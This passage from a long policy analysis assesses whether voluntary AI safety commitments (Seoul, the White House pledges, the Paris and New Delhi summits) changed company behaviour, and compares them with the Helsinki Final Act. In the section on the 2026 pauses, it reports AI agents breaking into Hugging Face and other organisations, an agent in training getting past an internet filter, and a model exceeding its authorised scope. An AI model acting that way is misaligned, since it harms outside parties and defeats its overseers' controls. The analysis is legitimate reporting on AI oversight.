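| February 2025 | The Midas Project | 16 original signatories | Publicly met every component | 6 met, 4 partly, 6 fell short |
| December 2025 | Zhang and colleagues | All 20 signatories | Published a framework for severe risks | 12 had, 8 had not |
| June 2026 | Future of Life Institute | 7 signatories among 9 graded companies | Published a safety framework | 5 had, 2 had not |

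The count of eight failures depends on how strictly one reads the promise. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six companies with no framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. The other two are IBM, which had summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung, which had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Accepting those two documents would reduce the count to six, but the companies promised a framework "focused on severe risks", and METR does not treat IBM's summary as one.

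The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) has the most recent figures, grading nine companies on evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026. Mistral and Z.ai still had no framework, almost 16 months after the deadline. The institute campaigns for strong action on catastrophic AI risk, and Axios noted in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) that several of the index's reviewers share that concern. Their views could affect the grades but are unlikely to affect the finding that two companies have no framework. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises open models, whose users can build in the safety controls they need. That argument concerns who should control a model's safety and doesn't explain why Mistral has not published the framework it agreed to publish.

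### How much of this came from Seoul

Some companies had frameworks before any government asked for one. Anthropic, which had worked on the idea with METR, published the first in September 2023, before the Bletchley summit. METR's original comparison, in August 2024, covered three policies. METR (2025) counted 12 by March 2025 and the same number in December.

The number of published frameworks rose sharply in the months around the Paris deadline and then stopped rising, as one would expect if the deadline had made companies publish. The EU's code of practice could also explain the rise, because it was being drafted over the same months and companies with European customers would have expected to need a framework anyway. But if the code had been the main cause, a few more frameworks should have followed when the EU published the final version in July 2025, and METR's list did not grow.

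The Seoul commitments most likely led several companies to publish their safety frameworks sooner, mostly companies that had not been early movers. They probably had little effect on Anthropic's. The timing is decent evidence for this, though testimony from people inside the companies that published in early 2025 would be better.

### Publishing a framework and following it

A company can publish a framework and leave out the hardest parts of what it agreed to. In its December 2025 review of the 12 frameworks, METR found that nine set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, nine gave conditions for halting deployment and eight gave conditions for halting development. Only six companies did all three: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates. All 20 signatories had promised to set thresholds and to halt development or deployment under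 certain conditions, so fewer than a third had put the whole promise into a published policy.

The thresholds are often too vague to test. According to a note in the Seoul text, "it should be possible to assess" whether a model has breached one. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the published frameworks, and every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Most scored near zero on committing to look for risks that nobody has identified yet. Many thresholds relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable condition, so an outsider could not tell whether a model had crossed the line, and the company's own staff might disagree about it.

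It is even harder to find out whether companies do what their frameworks require. The Future of Life Institute describes the frameworks at Anthropic and Meta as substantially implemented and those at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI as in progress. This assessment is based partly on companies' own answers to a survey, which xAI did not return. The institute's reviewers also found that almost no company gets a properly independent review of its safety evaluations.

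In at least one public case, a company has acted on its framework. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it could not clearly rule out that the model had reached a threshold in the company's policy. As Zhang and colleagues describe, it turned on stronger protections as a precaution. These made the model's safeguards harder to get around and its weights, the numbers it learned in training, harder to steal. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. The protections were a real burden, but the company could still release the product.

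### The White House promises of 2023

Researchers have tested a similar set of promises more systematically. In 2023, 15 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and Apple joined them in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, using their original wording, and applied them to all 16 companies, for a total of 480 judgements. A company scored a point only if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the question described. Press reports and leaks did not count.

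The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and Apple lowest, at 13 per cent. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 per cent and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

A score of zero in this study can mean that a company did nothing or that it did not disclose what it did. Only one of the eight commitments was about public reporting, and companies have good reasons not to describe how they protect model weights from theft, so the score for weight security may well understate what they do. That commitment also fits some signatories poorly because they hardly build models of their own. Apple had signed only five months before the study's cutoff for evidence.

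The study does not measure the commitments' effect either. The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, and companies that signed early tended to score higher. Perhaps the commitments had the most effect on the companies that took them most seriously, or perhaps the companies already doing these things were the most willing to sign. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments require companies to report what they did for each promise, partly so that outsiders can see whether anything changed.

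The 12 out of 20 at Seoul does not show a slightly better result than the 53 per cent for the White House promises, because the 53 per cent averages 30 different actions and the Seoul figure counts a single document. It is more useful to compare how the commitments were designed. Companies did not have to show how they were keeping the White House promises, but the Seoul commitments required them to publish their frameworks by a certain date, so three organisations could check on them without asking anyone for access.

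### The promise to stop

As of May 2025, Anthropic's policy was a "public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless adequate safeguards were in place, as quoted in *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025). In February 2026, the company dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. METR's *Published company policies* shows four more revisions since then.

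Anthropic's reason was a collective action problem. If one careful company stops while the others carry on, a less careful one still builds the dangerous model a little later, and the careful company loses its influence over how the industry behaves. This is a serious argument, because a promise to stop alone may not protect people when several companies are close together at the frontier.

But every company can reason in the same way. The reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned their pause commitments, in some cases by making them depend on what competitors do. Along with Anthropic, they are four of the six companies whose frameworks had covered the full Seoul promise. OpenAI's change was not a response to Anthropic's, since OpenAI's current framework dates from April 2025. METR's policy director, whom Zhang and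 colleagues quote, worried that giving up clear thresholds could lead to a "frog-boiling effect", in which risk rises gradually and there is never a point when anyone has to act.

In principle, the Seoul commitments should have eased companies' fear of being the only one to stop, because the signatories made their promises together. They failed to do this because each company set its own threshold, so one could continue past the point at which a rival had promised to stop. Nobody could verify that a competitor had stopped. DeepSeek and Alibaba had not signed, although both have made looser safety commitments within China. A company considering a pause in 2026 had no more assurance about its rivals than it would have had without the Seoul text.

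Anthropic seems to have broken its Seoul commitment, though the text gives no one the authority to settle the question. The text lets a company change its approach if it publishes its reasons, which Anthropic did. But that provision covers how companies meet their commitments, and it is a stretch to apply it to the commitment not to go ahead at all. The revised policy requires less of the company but is easier to monitor. Anthropic now publishes regular risk reports, and its board and a separate oversight trust must approve a report if the case for proceeding relies heavily on competitors posing greater risks.

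By the summer, Anthropic and OpenAI had both said they would support an option to slow or pause frontier development, but neither offered to go first. Their condition was that well-resourced companies in several countries, including the US and China, stopped together on terms everyone could verify.

### The pauses of 2026

Then, within weeks, both companies stopped some of their work without waiting for anyone else.

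In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. OpenAI then paused for two weeks the training that prepares its latest models for release, and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026; OpenAI, *Path to Astra*, 2026). At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests. A month later, it said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

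OpenAI went further in September and paused training of its top models. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) traces the pause to 20 September, when an agent in training got past an internet filter and queried an outside chatbot. The Associated Press instead linked it to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government sites. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

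Incidents best explain most of this. Each of the training pauses came soon after a company's own systems had done something nobody asked for. A company in that position has strong legal and commercial reasons to stop, whatever it signed in 2024. Public pressure is hard to separate from the incidents because they caused much of it. That pressure probably mattered more by September, when a US senator had opened an inquiry into OpenAI and the chief executive of Anthropic was calling on the whole industry to slow down.

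The strongest evidence that company policies affect behavior comes from early August. *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (Reuters, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it could not rule out that the unreleased GPT-6 Astra would reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability, and that it paused internal work on the model that did not meet stricter controls. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards at that level even during development, as METR had recorded the previous December, so the company acted more or less as its existing policy required. But the Hugging Face break-in had happened only weeks earlier, so even in this case the policy may not have been decisive.

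The evidence that the Seoul commitments changed company behavior is weak and mostly indirect. The shelved release looks most like what the text describes, since OpenAI tested a model, found a risk it could not yet contain and held the model back. But OpenAI would probably have delayed it anyway, because few customers would want an agent that exceeds its instructions. The commitments may have helped make such testing normal, which would be a real effect but hard to demonstrate. Records showing that executives weighed the commitments when making these decisions would strengthen the case considerably.

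Two leading companies paused work on their own while competitors carried on, which counts against the strongest version of Anthropic's argument, that competition makes a unilateral pause impossible. But these pauses mostly lasted weeks. Holding a model back for as long as it remained too dangerous, as companies promised at Seoul, would be a far greater sacrifice.

Another stoppage that year resulted from a government order, not a voluntary commitment. In June, days after Claude Fable 5's public release, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend it under an export-control directive that cited national security.

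### From pledge to law

In May 2024, Computer Weekly asked the British technology department when it would push for mandatory commitments. The department replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves" (*AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, 2024). Yoshua Bengio, who leads the scientific report begun at Bletchley, said at the time that the pledge would need regulation alongside it. Other governments have since introduced some regulation. The EU published its code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025, and California enacted Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) that September.

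| | Seoul commitments | EU code of practice | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | Publish one before the Paris summit | Have one before putting a model on the market | "Write, implement, comply with" and publish one |
| Thresholds | The point at which severe risks become "intolerable" | "Measurable" tiers, at least one of them beyond the model's current level | Thresholds for capabilities that "could pose a catastrophic risk" |
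| Legal status | Voluntary | Voluntary, but a recognised way to show compliance with the EU AI Act | Binding since 1 January 2026 |

The EU code tightens some of the loose wording in the Seoul text. Risk tiers must be measurable, and one must lie beyond what the model can already do, so a company has to plan for the next level of danger before reaching it. A company that changes its framework must log how and why, with a version number and a date, which is more exact than Seoul's request for reasons in a public update. It must also tell the EU's AI Office why it decided to proceed with a model. A company that does not sign must show by other means that it meets the underlying law. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Mistral have signed the whole code. xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined to sign.

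SB 53 bears most directly on the gap between publishing a framework and following it. The words "comply with" turn a company's own policy into a legal duty. New York's RAISE Act, whose text is nearly identical, takes effect in January 2027. (A later section deals with the penalties and reach of these laws.)

When the law requires a company to follow its own policy, the company has a reason to promise less in it. Anthropic dropped its pause pledge, its most demanding promise, in the second month after SB 53 took effect. It cited competition, and there is no evidence that the law played a part, but other companies' lawyers will see the same incentive. Anthropic now keeps both its older voluntary policy and a separate framework written to satisfy California and the EU. The framework covers cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, which the voluntary policy leaves out, so the law has widened the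 range of risks for which Anthropic answers.

It is uncertain how much of this legislation is due to Seoul. Zhang and colleagues write that the companies' frameworks informed the rules in the EU, California and New York. But those frameworks began with Anthropic and METR in 2023, and legislators could have copied them without the summit. The summit probably helped by getting companies from several continents to accept the idea of safety frameworks in front of governments, which made it harder for them to argue later that requiring one was unreasonable.

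### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord at the White House. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) reports that the accord provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, and that Trump said he would name someone to oversee it. He called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court.

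The auditor is the main addition, since in the Seoul text companies commit only to explain "how, if at all", outsiders help to assess their models and their adherence to their frameworks. In June 2026 the Future of Life Institute found no audit mechanism in the frameworks of Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI, and judged that nobody at DeepMind clearly had the authority to halt a deployment independently of the chief executives. An auditor with access to internal records could establish whether a company follows its own framework, which public documents have mostly not shown. How much the public learns will depend on who chooses the auditor, what the auditor may see and whether the findings are published.

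The accord covers fewer companies than the Seoul commitments did. Microsoft, Amazon and every company outside the United States are not signatories. All six signatories had published frameworks by March 2025, so the accord does nothing about companies that never published one. It also sets no penalty for a company that dismisses its auditor or ignores the findings. If the signatories included the outside audit in the frameworks they publish under SB 53, California could probably penalize them for breaking that commitment.

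## The Paris statement of 2025 and the New Delhi declaration of 2026

The Paris summit of February 2025 was the deadline for the companies' safety frameworks, but France renamed it the AI Action Summit and built the programme around innovation, investment, culture and access, as Laura Caroli describes in *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis for the Washington think tank CSIS. The United States and Britain declined to sign the closing statement. A year later in New Delhi, both endorsed a declaration together with 85 other countries. The American position had hardly changed, and what India left out of the second text mostly explains the different outcome.

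### What 58 countries signed in Paris

The Paris signatories agreed on six broad priorities, including wider access to AI, less concentrated markets and better coordination of international governance. They attached a few concrete steps. Nine of the 58 signatories, including France, India, Germany and Kenya, launched a platform and incubator for "public interest AI" to support shared data, computing power and technical help for countries that lack them. The signatories also welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use at the International Energy Agency (IEA), backed a network of observatories on AI and jobs, and repeated an earlier UN promise to create a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI governance.

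Fifty-eight countries and two regional organisations, the EU and the African Union Commission, signed the Paris statement. The Élysée's *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive pour la population* (2025) and the office of the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) both list these 60 signatories. Digital Watch's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) lists 73 because it includes Estonia twice and adds bodies such as UNESCO and the company Hugging Face.

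That is twice as many countries as at Bletchley, but six of the original 28 are missing: the United States, Britain, Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Turkey. A missing name does not prove a refusal, since a government may not have got round to signing.

### The British and American reasons

On the day, a Downing Street spokesman said Britain had not signed because the text gave too little practical clarity on global governance and did not deal properly with the harder questions of national security (LBC, *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns*). He denied that Britain was following the Americans. The next month, the technology minister Clark (2025) added in a written answer, *Artificial Intelligence*, that British officials had worked hard on the wording but could not agree all of it with the others. Britain did sign separate agreements in Paris on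 sustainability, cybersecurity and AI's impact on the workforce. In July, another minister, Twycross (2025), repeated the original two reasons in a letter.

The complaint about national security is stronger than the one about practical clarity. At Bletchley the governments had named cybersecurity and biotechnology as areas of special concern, and the Paris statement mentions neither. The complaint about clarity is harder to take at face value, because fifteen months earlier Britain had drafted a declaration that repeatedly used the phrase "as appropriate". None of the three explanations identifies a sentence that Britain wanted to add or remove.

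The United States gave no reason at first, Pineau, Kar-Gupta and MacAskill reported for Reuters. Vice President JD Vance's speech at the summit is the closest thing to an official explanation. He told the other leaders that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future, according to the transcript in The Spectator's *Read*, and he attacked European rules that he thought burdened American companies. Caroli relays reports that the Americans disliked the statement's emphasis on multilateralism and its references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment.

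*What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a RUSI commentary by the AI-risk researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, cites a more specific account in the Times, which reported that the United States had stipulated that the statement must not refer to existential risk, AI's environmental impact or the United Nations. If so, France met only one of the three conditions. The signed text refers to the UN General Assembly twice and has a passage on AI and energy. It does not mention existential risk, but neither did the draft that leaked before the summit, so nobody can tell from the text whether France removed the subject to satisfy the United States or never wanted it included.

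France had left little time for bargaining. The European Commission sent EU governments what it called the final version on 4 February, a week before the signing, according to a note by the Council of the European Union (2025). The Council of the European Union's *End of written procedure* (2025) records that all of them had approved it by the evening of 6 February. A copy dated 7 February, in the Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), differs in substance from the signed text in only one sentence. In that copy the participants claimed to have worked towards a map of existing AI governance, while in the signed text they only take note of discussions in other forums. Any larger concession to Washington or London that week would have meant going back to the 27 EU governments for approval.

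### Does a refusal show that the text mattered?

Two governments refused to sign the text, which might suggest that it had some substance. Britain risked offending a close neighbour by refusing, and it seems odd to do that over words that required nothing of anyone.

Britain said it refused to sign the Paris statement because the text required too little. The Future of Life Institute had urged countries not to sign for much the same reason. A country can refuse to sign a text because it is empty, so Britain's refusal is not evidence that the statement had hidden content.

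The American refusal to sign is better evidence that the statement had content, but only for the passage on a UN dialogue and panel. The phrases about diversity and sustainability created no work for any government, while the promise of a dialogue and panel supported institutions that would exist and might one day recommend rules. A government that wants to keep AI policy out of the UN has good reason not to endorse such a promise, since others could later cite its signature against it. Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser, was still attacking the UN dialogue by name a year later, which suggests the objection was real.

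On a rival reading, refusing risked so little that a government might do it whatever it thought of the text. Most of the evidence fits this. Neither country lost anything by refusing, and Britain promised to take part in all future summits. Worldcrunch called the statement the first international document drafted since President Trump's return to office, so it gave his administration an early chance to show its priorities. The refusal was also easy to predict. Transformer's *Leaked*, which published the draft, questioned whether the administration would accept the language on diversity and sustainability, and an expert consulted for the article said Britain should consider declining if the Americans did.

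Both readings are partly right about the United States, which had a real objection to the UN process and faced almost no consequences for expressing it. The refusals show that the words had political meaning for the governments that rejected them, but not that signing would have changed anyone's conduct. The comparison on safety does not favor the signatories, because Ó hÉigeartaigh judged just after the summit that the two countries that refused to sign had the strongest technical expertise on AI security.

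### What India asked governments to endorse

The New Delhi declaration has seven themes, which India called "chakras", and a set of initiatives to go with them. Most of the initiatives are collections of shared material. One gathers successful uses of AI that other countries could copy, and another holds tools, benchmarks and good practice for making systems trustworthy. The initiatives also include a network for scientific institutions, a charter on wider access to AI, and guidance on retraining workers and saving energy.

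The *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (Embassy of India, Belgrade, 2026) is only a few pages long and uses the word "voluntary" ten times and "non-binding" three times. Nine of the uses of "voluntary" describe the summit's own initiatives and guidelines, and the other describes measures by industry. The governments rarely adopt these initiatives. Six times they "take note" of one, a phrase that at the UN conventionally expresses neither approval nor disapproval. Their firmest undertaking is to remain "committed to advancing our shared aspirations".

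India appears to have intended the declaration to be non-binding and widely endorsed. A draft that the Council of the European Union (2026) circulated before the summit already contained the closing reference to "voluntary and non-binding guidelines and principles". On the last day, the Indian technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, told reporters that there was already huge consensus and "we are just trying to maximize the number" of endorsements, according to Common Dreams. He hoped for more than 80, and the embassy's list has 87 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund.

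At the summit, leading Indian and foreign AI companies voluntarily promised to publish anonymised statistics on how people use their models and to improve testing across languages and cultural settings. Unlike the Seoul commitments, these promises do not cover dangerous capabilities or conditions for stopping. As of late 2026, it is unclear whether any company has delivered something because of them. Anthropic had been publishing data on the use of its models since February 2025, and OpenAI released a large study of ChatGPT use that September. If either company published another such report, it would keep the promise without showing that the promise had any effect. Test results in languages that a company had previously neglected would be stronger evidence of an effect.

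### How the United States could sign

Kratsios, who led the American delegation to New Delhi, said there, "We totally reject global governance of AI". The Daily Tribune (2026) reported his remarks before the declaration came out, and Common Dreams concluded that the United States would apparently not sign. The United States did sign, which is consistent with his remarks because the declaration contains no provisions for global governance.

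An American official could defend the New Delhi declaration at home. It does not contain the word "governance". It also does not mention the United Nations, diversity, inclusivity or the environment, terms that had reportedly troubled the Americans in Paris. Its section on energy-efficient AI comes closest to discussing the environment, but treats energy mainly as a matter of cost and resources. The governments also affirmed respect for national sovereignty and national laws, and recognised the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures".

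Kratsios welcomed the series' change of name from "AI Safety" to "AI Impact" as "clearly a positive development", SpaceDaily reported, and contrasted it with the UN's dialogue, which he accused of keeping up an atmosphere of fear. It looks much more as if the text was changed to suit the American position than as if the American position changed to suit the text. It is unclear whether India cut the contested terms to win Washington's signature, but a host seeking as many endorsements as possible would have had strong reason to.

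### Kak and Russell on the wide endorsement

Amba Kak, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large AI companies, took the declaration's broad support as a sign that its content was weak. The list of endorsers supports her view, since it includes both Russia and Ukraine, as well as Iran, Israel, Cuba and the United States. Governments with so little else in common can agree most easily on a text that requires nothing of them.

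An agreement can have both wide support and strong content. Every UN member state belongs to the Montreal Protocol, which has forced deep cuts in the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. But that treaty gave countries reasons to join, including restrictions on trade with non-members and money for poorer members. The New Delhi declaration had no such inducements, so Kak's is the simplest explanation for its wide support.

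Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and a prominent voice on AI risk, was more forgiving. He thought it mattered that there were any commitments at all, because governments could later build binding ones on them. He had been harsher a year earlier, when he described the failure to address catastrophic risks in the Paris draft as "negligence of an unprecedented magnitude", according to Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit*.

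Russell's mechanism is plausible and has arguably worked once, since California made companies' published safety frameworks enforceable after the Seoul commitments had spread them. In that case, the voluntary promise and the later law covered the same subject. The New Delhi declaration's initiatives are libraries and guidebooks, which contain almost nothing that a law on dangerous models could reuse, so Kak's argument fits the declaration better. Russell's could still apply to the New Delhi companies' promise on usage data, which a legislature could easily turn into a reporting duty.

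### From safety to action to impact

The names of the summits changed along with the subject, as the wording of the three texts shows.

| | Bletchley, 2023 | Paris, 2025 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The danger | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm" | "Risks of AI to information integrity" | "Potential security aspects" |
| The companies | A "particularly strong responsibility" for safety | "We note the voluntary commitments" made at earlier summits | "Industry-led voluntary measures" |
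| Governments' next task | Identify risks and write policies based on them | Reduce digital divides and take part in a UN dialogue | Encourage adoption and share resources |

The words "risk", "safety" and "harm" no longer appear anywhere in the New Delhi declaration. In Paris, governments at least commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits, which the New Delhi declaration does not mention.

There is a reasonable case for the change. Most of the countries that joined after Bletchley do not build frontier models and have little say in how others build them, so whether their schools and hospitals can use AI is a more practical question for them. In 2023 the British minister Paul Scully presented tackling the risks as a condition for enjoying the benefits (Scully (2023), in *Update on the AI Safety Summit*), but a government with no frontier company could fairly reply that it had yet to see those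 benefits.

But the new agenda did not satisfy the people who had criticised Bletchley for neglecting present harms. Ó hÉigeartaigh found that discussion of current harms in Paris was also "notably muted". The Paris statement referred to human rights several times and to gender equality once, while the New Delhi declaration mentions neither. The summits moved away from both speculative dangers and those already affecting workers.

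Ó hÉigeartaigh nonetheless advised against steering the Indian summit back to safety. He thought that covering extreme risks, social harms and economic growth in one meeting would produce a diluted text on all three, and that security needed its own narrower process, which the United States might accept more easily. On his view, the shift is harmless if the safety work continues elsewhere. Some of it did, through the testing institutes and the scientific report. But neither can bring heads of government together, and the summits no longer brought them together to discuss safety.

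### What the hosts gained

Critics who call the summits photo opportunities have a good deal of evidence from Paris. President Macron announced €109 billion of investment in French AI, most or all of it private. The president of the European Commission then announced a €200 billion programme, €150 billion of it pledged by private companies. Caroli writes that Macron used the event to present France as Europe's leader in AI. NewsX (2026) reports that in New Delhi, Vaishnaw claimed more than $250 billion in infrastructure commitments and called the summit a "grand success".

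These sums are announcements, not records of spending, and the people who made them had an interest in large numbers. The summits may also have had little to do with the investments. Data centres take months to plan, so many of these projects must have been under way before the summits began. A summit gives a company an occasion to announce a decision alongside a national leader. It may occasionally persuade a hesitant investor, but neither host has given figures for that.

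The charge of exclusion applies more to the subject of AI safety than to people. Paris was far more open than Bletchley, with more than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries. According to the AI Action Summit's *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit*, the organisers had consulted 800 companies and civil society organisations. But the lead organiser, Anne Bouverot, dismissed existential risk as "science fiction", and the International AI Safety Report was discussed in a back room. Researchers who wanted to talk about security threats or company safety frameworks hired hotel rooms around the city.

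At Seoul, governments and companies had agreed that Paris would be the place to define international risk thresholds, but Paris "went the other way", in the words of TVC News. The signed statement contains no threshold and no plan to write one. Many companies had published their frameworks by then, but Caroli reports that none presented one at the official event, where they preferred to show off new products. Transformer's verdict that Paris ignored the Seoul promises entirely is slightly too harsh, because companies did publish frameworks for the deadline. But the governments' half of the work lapsed when the host changed the agenda, and no one was responsible for objecting.

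Self-interest also keeps the series going. A summit is expensive, and governments volunteer to host because they expect prestige and investment in return. The photo opportunity would be a reasonable reward for hosting if the meeting also achieved its purpose. A host could easily arrange both. France, for example, could have given the companies an hour on the main stage to present their frameworks and answer questions, without asking any other government to sign anything.

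### The five questions applied to both texts

| | Paris statement | New Delhi declaration |
|---|---|---|
| What was promised? | A public-interest platform, two sets of observatories and support for UN bodies; nothing binding | To foster "shared understanding" and continue cooperating; nothing binding |
| Could anyone check it? | Yes for the new bodies, hardly at all for the six priorities | Only whether the shared resources exist |
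| What was done? | The UN panel had its 40 members by February 2026, and the IEA set a launch date for its observatory | India produced guidance and playbooks; there is little evidence of use |
| What would have happened otherwise? | Probably most of the same | Probably much the same, though some resources might not exist |
| What else could they have had? | A session on the Seoul frameworks; narrower agreements | A date for reporting back; a second, stronger text for willing countries |

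More of what the Paris statement promised was delivered than its critics expected, but the statement itself had little effect. Governments had already agreed to the UN panel and dialogue in the Global Digital Compact of 2024 and only reaffirmed that agreement in Paris. The IEA's director announced at the summit that the energy observatory would open two months later, on 10 April (Climate Action), so his staff had presumably begun work long before any government signed. The public-interest platform is the most likely to owe something to the summit, because France organised it as one of the event's main results, but its nine founders could have launched it without the other 49 signatures.

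Ten months is a short time to judge the New Delhi libraries and guidebooks, whose value depends on whether officials and developers use them. India could fairly easily show whether they do by publishing how many organisations have contributed to each one and how many have taken material from it.

The alternatives were modest too. After Vance's speech, the United States was not realistically going to accept common risk thresholds in Paris. Britain refused the general statement but signed three agreements on single subjects at the same meeting, which suggests that narrower agreements were more achievable. In New Delhi, India could have kept its broad declaration and offered a second text to governments willing to go further, much as South Korea had separate texts for leaders and ministers in 2024. In the second text, a dozen countries might have promised to publish their testing plans by the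 Geneva summit. India would have needed only those countries' consent, and the United States could have signed the broad declaration alone.

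## The Helsinki Final Act of 1975

People who defend declarations without enforcement often cite the Helsinki Final Act. The leaders of 35 states, including Gerald Ford and Leonid Brezhnev, signed it on 1 August 1975 at the end of the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe (CSCE). It was not a treaty and carried no penalties, and many Americans considered it a concession to Moscow. Communist rule collapsed across Eastern Europe fourteen years later, and some historians partly credit the Final Act. If they are right, a non-binding text can matter a great deal, and organizers of AI summits might learn from how this one did.

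### What the 35 states promised

The Soviet Union first proposed a European security conference in 1954. Western governments held back for years because they thought it would strengthen the Soviet position, according to the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library. They agreed only with détente, the easing of Cold War tension in the early 1970s. The United States, Canada and every European state except Albania and Andorra took part in the negotiations, which lasted two years.

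The Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe's *Final Act* (1975) begins with ten principles. In the third, the signatories accept all frontiers in Europe as inviolable, which Soviet leaders badly wanted after redrawing borders in the Second World War. In the seventh, they promise to respect human rights, including freedom of thought, conscience and religion, and confirm that individuals have a right to know their rights and act on them. The sixth forbids intervention in another state's internal affairs, so Eastern governments could dismiss foreign criticism of their human rights record as interference.

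Michael Cotey Morgan argues in *The Final Act* (2018) that the signatories set rules for revising the status quo instead of cementing it. He therefore considers it misleading to describe the agreement, as historians often do, as a trade in which the West recognised the borders and the East accepted human rights. The wording partly supports him, since the first principle lets states change frontiers "by peaceful means and by agreement", which left room for Germany to reunite. The historian Sarah Snyder also points out in *Jerry, Don't Go* that the Soviet Union had already achieved many of its aims on borders through earlier treaties with West Germany, so the West was conceding less than it seemed.

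Other parts of the Final Act are more practical. Governments promised to give 21 days' notice of military exercises involving more than 25,000 troops. They would reconsider rejected applications for family reunification at "reasonably short intervals", and charge for a repeat application only if they granted it. If they expelled a foreign journalist, they would give the reasons. Many other promises, such as easing travel procedures "gradually" or taking measures "which they consider appropriate", were as loose as those at Bletchley. But if officials refused to let a Soviet citizen join her husband abroad, she could compare her treatment with the text and find specific differences.

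### Why it was not a treaty

The American negotiators insisted throughout that the text should not be legally binding, with some support from Britain and West Germany. *Memorandum From Denis Clift of the National Security Council Staff*, written in July 1975, lists three safeguards. First, the signatories declared the Final Act "not eligible for registration" under the UN Charter, which requires states to register every treaty. Second, Finland, as host, would send the UN a letter stating that the document was neither a treaty nor an international agreement. Third, in the closing lines the signatories express only their "determination to act" in accordance with the text, which is a political commitment.

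The tenth principle also treats the Final Act as separate from law. In it, states promise to conform with their legal obligations and "furthermore" to implement the Final Act. The second promise would be unnecessary if the Final Act were itself a legal obligation.

Washington was presumably concerned about borders. The United States had never recognised the Soviet annexation of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, and a binding promise on borders would have been harder to reconcile with that position. So the lack of legal force was at least partly the democracies' choice, and not simply the most that Moscow would accept.

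### "Jerry, don't go"

A week before the signing, President Ford met Americans of East European descent at the White House and described the two main objections to the conference (Ford, 1975, *Text of Remarks at a Meeting With Representatives of Americans*). Some people feared that it would endorse Soviet control of Eastern Europe. Others called it a meaningless exercise, because the declarations were "neither legally binding nor enforceable", but still worried that it would lead the West to lower its guard.

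The louder complaint was about Soviet control. *The Wall Street Journal* ran an editorial headlined "Jerry, Don't Go". Ronald Reagan said he was against the agreement, Senator Henry Jackson called it "one-sided", and the exiled writer Alexander Solzhenitsyn called it a betrayal of Eastern Europe. In a sample of White House mail that Snyder cites, 558 letters opposed the agreement and 32 supported it. *The New York Times* expected Moscow to immediately get what it wanted, while the West would wait years to learn whether the Soviet Union would keep its "vague promises".

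Many critics wrongly thought the Final Act recognised the annexation of the Baltic states. Their doubts about its human rights promises were more reasonable. Governments had been adopting human rights texts since 1948, as a review of *The Helsinki Effect* recalls, and authoritarian states had usually deflected complaints by citing the principle of non-intervention. Some sceptics compared the Final Act with the Kellogg-Briand Pact of 1928, whose parties renounced war and then fought the Second World War. But that pact was a binding treaty, so its failure shows that legal force doesn't guarantee compliance either.

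Ford replied that the West was giving up nothing, since it already did what the text required, and that the East was making a public commitment that would give the world a "yardstick" for its conduct. If it all failed, he said, Europe would be "no worse off". Ford was assuming, as Ciaran Martin did in defending Bletchley, that a failed declaration does no harm. People worried about Western defences denied this. The yardstick was Ford's better argument, but he did not explain who would judge the East's conduct against it.

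### How citizens came to monitor their own governments

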